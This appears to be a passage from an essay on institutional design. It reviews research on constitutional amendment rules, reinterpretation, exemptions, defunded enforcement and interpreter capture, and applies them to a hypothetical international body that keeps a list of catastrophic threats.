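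If five of the nine members could raise the requirement for additions from five votes to nine, an adversary who controlled five members for one day could make every later addition require a unanimous vote. Changing a threshold should therefore require as many votes as the old threshold or the new one, whichever is higher, so raising it to nine would take nine votes.

### Whether the written rule matters

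These safeguards are worth designing only if written rules affect how often people change a text. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) examined 790 current and former constitutions and found no statistically significant effect for the formal amendment procedures. It concluded that amendment culture, meaning shared attitudes about whether amendments are desirable, predicts change better than the choice of rule does. It measured culture by the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution.

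Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, objects that the amendment rate of a country's previous constitution isn't a measure of culture. A country that often amended its last constitution may often amend its present one for many reasons, and including the old rate in the analysis can hide the effect of the amendment rule. If a country carried its old amendment rule over into the new constitution, the old rate partly measures that rule. Tsebelis also objects to including dictatorships, whose rulers can ignore the constitution.

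He built an index of rigidity for 94 democracies by adding up the share of votes needed in each elected body that must approve an amendment. Greece's three-fifths and simple-majority votes, for example, give it a score of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. In countries with two chambers, the score rises the more the chambers differ in party makeup, because similar chambers are less of an obstacle. Minor hurdles, such as an extra reading, add 0.01.

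The average democracy in his data passed about 0.28 amendments a year, or about one every four years. An increase of one standard deviation in rigidity was associated with about 0.06 fewer amendments a year. The correlation was about −0.34, so differences in rigidity account for only about 11% of the variation in amendment rates.

Tsebelis expects much of the remaining variation. Strict rules prevent amendments, but countries with lenient rules may amend often or hardly ever, because a lenient rule only allows amendments. He asked experts to rate each amendment's importance and found this pattern most clearly for the most important ones. Rigid constitutions consistently had few of these, while flexible ones varied widely. Taken alone, the difference between rigid and flexible constitutions in the average rate of these amendments was not quite statistically significant.

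His index has weaknesses too. It counts only the first amendment procedure a constitution lists, apart from a tiny deduction for alternatives, and ignores stricter rules for particular articles. It also measures only the written rules, although one party can sometimes meet a two-thirds requirement alone, as in Hungary. Researchers also disagree about which constitutions are rigid. Across 66 countries, the correlation between Tsebelis's index and Ginsburg and Melton's was only 0.09.

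How to measure culture is just as unsettled. *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (Tarabar and Young, 2019) used survey-based measures of national culture for up to 128 periods of constitutional history in 54 countries. More individualistic societies amended more often, and those more averse to uncertainty amended less. After accounting for these traits, a country's earlier amendment rate no longer reliably predicted how often it amended.

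US states allow a closer comparison because they share a national government and much of their legal tradition. Dixon and Holden had earlier developed a model predicting that thresholds become too strict as voting bodies grow. They tested this idea on 4,372 yearly observations from 41 states. An increase of one standard deviation in the size of the lower house was associated with 0.27 fewer amendments a year, a drop of about 15%.

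Chance may be part of the explanation. If every member decides by tossing a coin, at least six of nine will agree to a change 25% of the time, but at least twelve of eighteen will agree only 12% of the time, because a larger body's vote is usually closer to an even split. Size should matter much less under a simple majority rule, and Dixon and Holden's data fit this prediction.

The evidence for an effect of legislature size is not conclusive. When Dixon and Holden used each state's total number of amendments instead of yearly data, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Legislatures also seldom change size, so the yearly figures may reflect other lasting differences between states. The effect of the voting rule is even less clear. Dixon and Holden estimate that a 60% requirement reduced amendments by 0.6 a year and a two-thirds requirement by only 0.24, although two-thirds is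 stricter. But in a companion chapter, Dixon describes their results as showing a clear effect for two-thirds and none for 60%.

Dixon also reports that states that amended their constitutions in one year were 2.8 times as likely as other states to do so again two years later. Frequent use may make amendment seem normal, but states with long, detailed constitutions may also have more to correct.

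The evidence suggests that the written rule has a modest effect, probably larger for important changes than for trivial ones. The founders of a threat-list body could not choose its culture, but they could influence its early habits. If the members updated technical entries every few months, they would be less likely to treat the list as untouchable when a new weapon appeared. They might also become too comfortable approving exemptions, so the routine updates should not include any.

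### Changing what the words mean

Members who cannot change a text may still be able to change its effect, as the US Senate did with its own rules. Ending debate on a nomination used to take 60 votes, and ending debate on a change to the written rules takes two-thirds of the senators voting. In 2013, Democrats wanted to confirm judges and officials with fewer votes. The presiding officer ruled that ending debate still took 60, and a majority overturned the ruling 52 to 48, leaving the written 60-vote requirement in place. Republicans used the same method in 2017 to extend the change to Supreme Court nominees.

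The Constitution itself has changed in similar ways. Congress approved the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex, but too few states ratified it before the deadline. Even without that amendment, the Supreme Court began in 1976 to apply a stricter test to laws that treated men and women differently, based on the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868. Five of the nine justices are enough to make such a change.

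According to Dixon, the legal scholar David Strauss argues that formal amendments in the United States are largely irrelevant because courts will eventually adopt a change with broad and lasting support even without an amendment, and an amendment that lacks such support will achieve little.

Dixon is not convinced, partly because "eventually" can be a long time. In 1918, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against child labor. Congress proposed an amendment in 1924 to overcome the decision, but too few states ratified it. The court did not reverse itself until 1941, and Dixon doubts it would have waited so long if the amendment had been ratified. A planetary defense that took 17 years to recognize a new weapon through reinterpretation would be useless against it.

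Courts also have less freedom to reinterpret precise rules than broad principles. A judge can decide that "equal protection" covers sex discrimination, but can't easily read "two Senators from each State" as three. Most US amendments since the Bill of Rights, apart from those that followed the Civil War, have concerned precise matters such as elections and terms of office.

The founders could limit reinterpretation by writing exact entries, such as a list of genetic sequences, but exact entries would miss slightly altered versions. A broad entry, such as "any pathogen designed to spread between people", would cover those versions, but someone would have to decide what "designed" means.

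### Exemptions, budgets and exits

*Exemptions* leave an entry in place but reduce what it covers, as the aircraft exemption for UV-328 did. The most dangerous kind lets the restricted party decide whether it qualifies. The whaling convention allows each government to issue permits to kill whales for research, and Japan used this provision to keep whaling after the moratorium. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic program did not qualify, but by then the program had been running for years. On a threat list, someone other than the petitioner should decide whether an exemption applies.

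*Starved enforcement* leaves the text intact but removes the money or staff to apply it. In December 2014, the US Congress used an ordinary budget law to bar the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. Marijuana remained in the strictest federal drug schedule, but the federal government could no longer fully enforce the list in states with such laws.

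Whoever sets the shield's budget could do the same by turning off the sensors that detect one kind of replicator. The members could treat any cut in enforcement below a set minimum as a weakening amendment. They would need independent tests of the sensors to detect unannounced cuts.

*Exit* is open to members who can neither change a list nor evade it, as when Japan left the whaling commission. For a member of the shield, threatening to leave might be enough. If a state hosted a fifth of the sensors, it could demand an exemption as a condition of staying, and the other members would have to either grant it or lose the coverage those sensors provide. A long notice period would give them time to replace the sensors, but a determined state could still switch its own off before the period ended.

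### Power for the interpreters

A stricter amendment rule gives interpreters more freedom because it makes them harder to overrule. Tsebelis made this argument about constitutional courts, and his *Changing the Rules* (2025) reports evidence that more rigid constitutions are associated with more independent courts. It cites an earlier study of Italy, which found that the Constitutional Court challenged laws more often when political divisions made the constitution harder to amend.

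Tsebelis's core also shows how much freedom interpreters would have. With the nine members again at points 1 to 9, from the narrowest reading of an entry to the broadest, an interpreter can choose any reading that too few members want to reverse:

| Votes needed to overrule a reading | Readings that would stand |
|---|---|
| 6 | 4 to 6 |
| 7 | 3 to 7 |
| 9 | 1 to 9 |
| 5 to broaden, 7 to narrow | 5 to 7 |

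Under unanimity, an interpreter could adopt the reading that member 1 wants, and the other eight could not reverse it. The last rule limits harmful readings better because five members can reverse one that is too narrow.

It is less certain that strict rules make informal change more common. *The determinants of constitutional amendability* calls this "far from clear", partly because researchers disagree about how to measure it. Even if strict rules did not make reinterpretation more frequent, they would make each harmful reading harder to correct.

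Interpreters may also be easier to capture than the amending body. If an adversary has a one-in-ten chance of capturing each person, it captures a single interpreter 10% of the time and a majority of a three-person panel 2.8% of the time. Both are far more likely than capturing the seven members needed to remove an entry, so an adversary would target the interpreters first.

Letting members overrule the interpreter easily would restore most of the protection. If five members can reverse a reading that narrows the list, an adversary needs both the interpreter and five members to keep that reading in force. The chance of that is about 0.009%. The members would have to notice the reading in time, so it should be public and take effect only after a waiting period. Under a similar power in Canada's constitution, a legislature can suspend most constitutional rights by an ordinary majority, even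 after a court has ruled against it, but it must renew the decision every five years. A threat-list body would want its members to be able to overrule only readings that narrow the list, because otherwise five members could use the power to exempt a weapon.

Interpreters can also claim power over amendments. In 1973, India's Supreme Court ruled that parliament could not amend away the constitution's "basic structure", although no clause set that limit. A court with this power could protect a threat list from a captured supermajority, but it could also strike down an urgent addition. The members could not overcome that decision by amending the rules, because the same court would judge that amendment too. The founders should state whether interpreters may cancel amendments. If they may, they need the same safeguards against capture as other veto holders, including fixed terms and a requirement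 that more than one of them agree.
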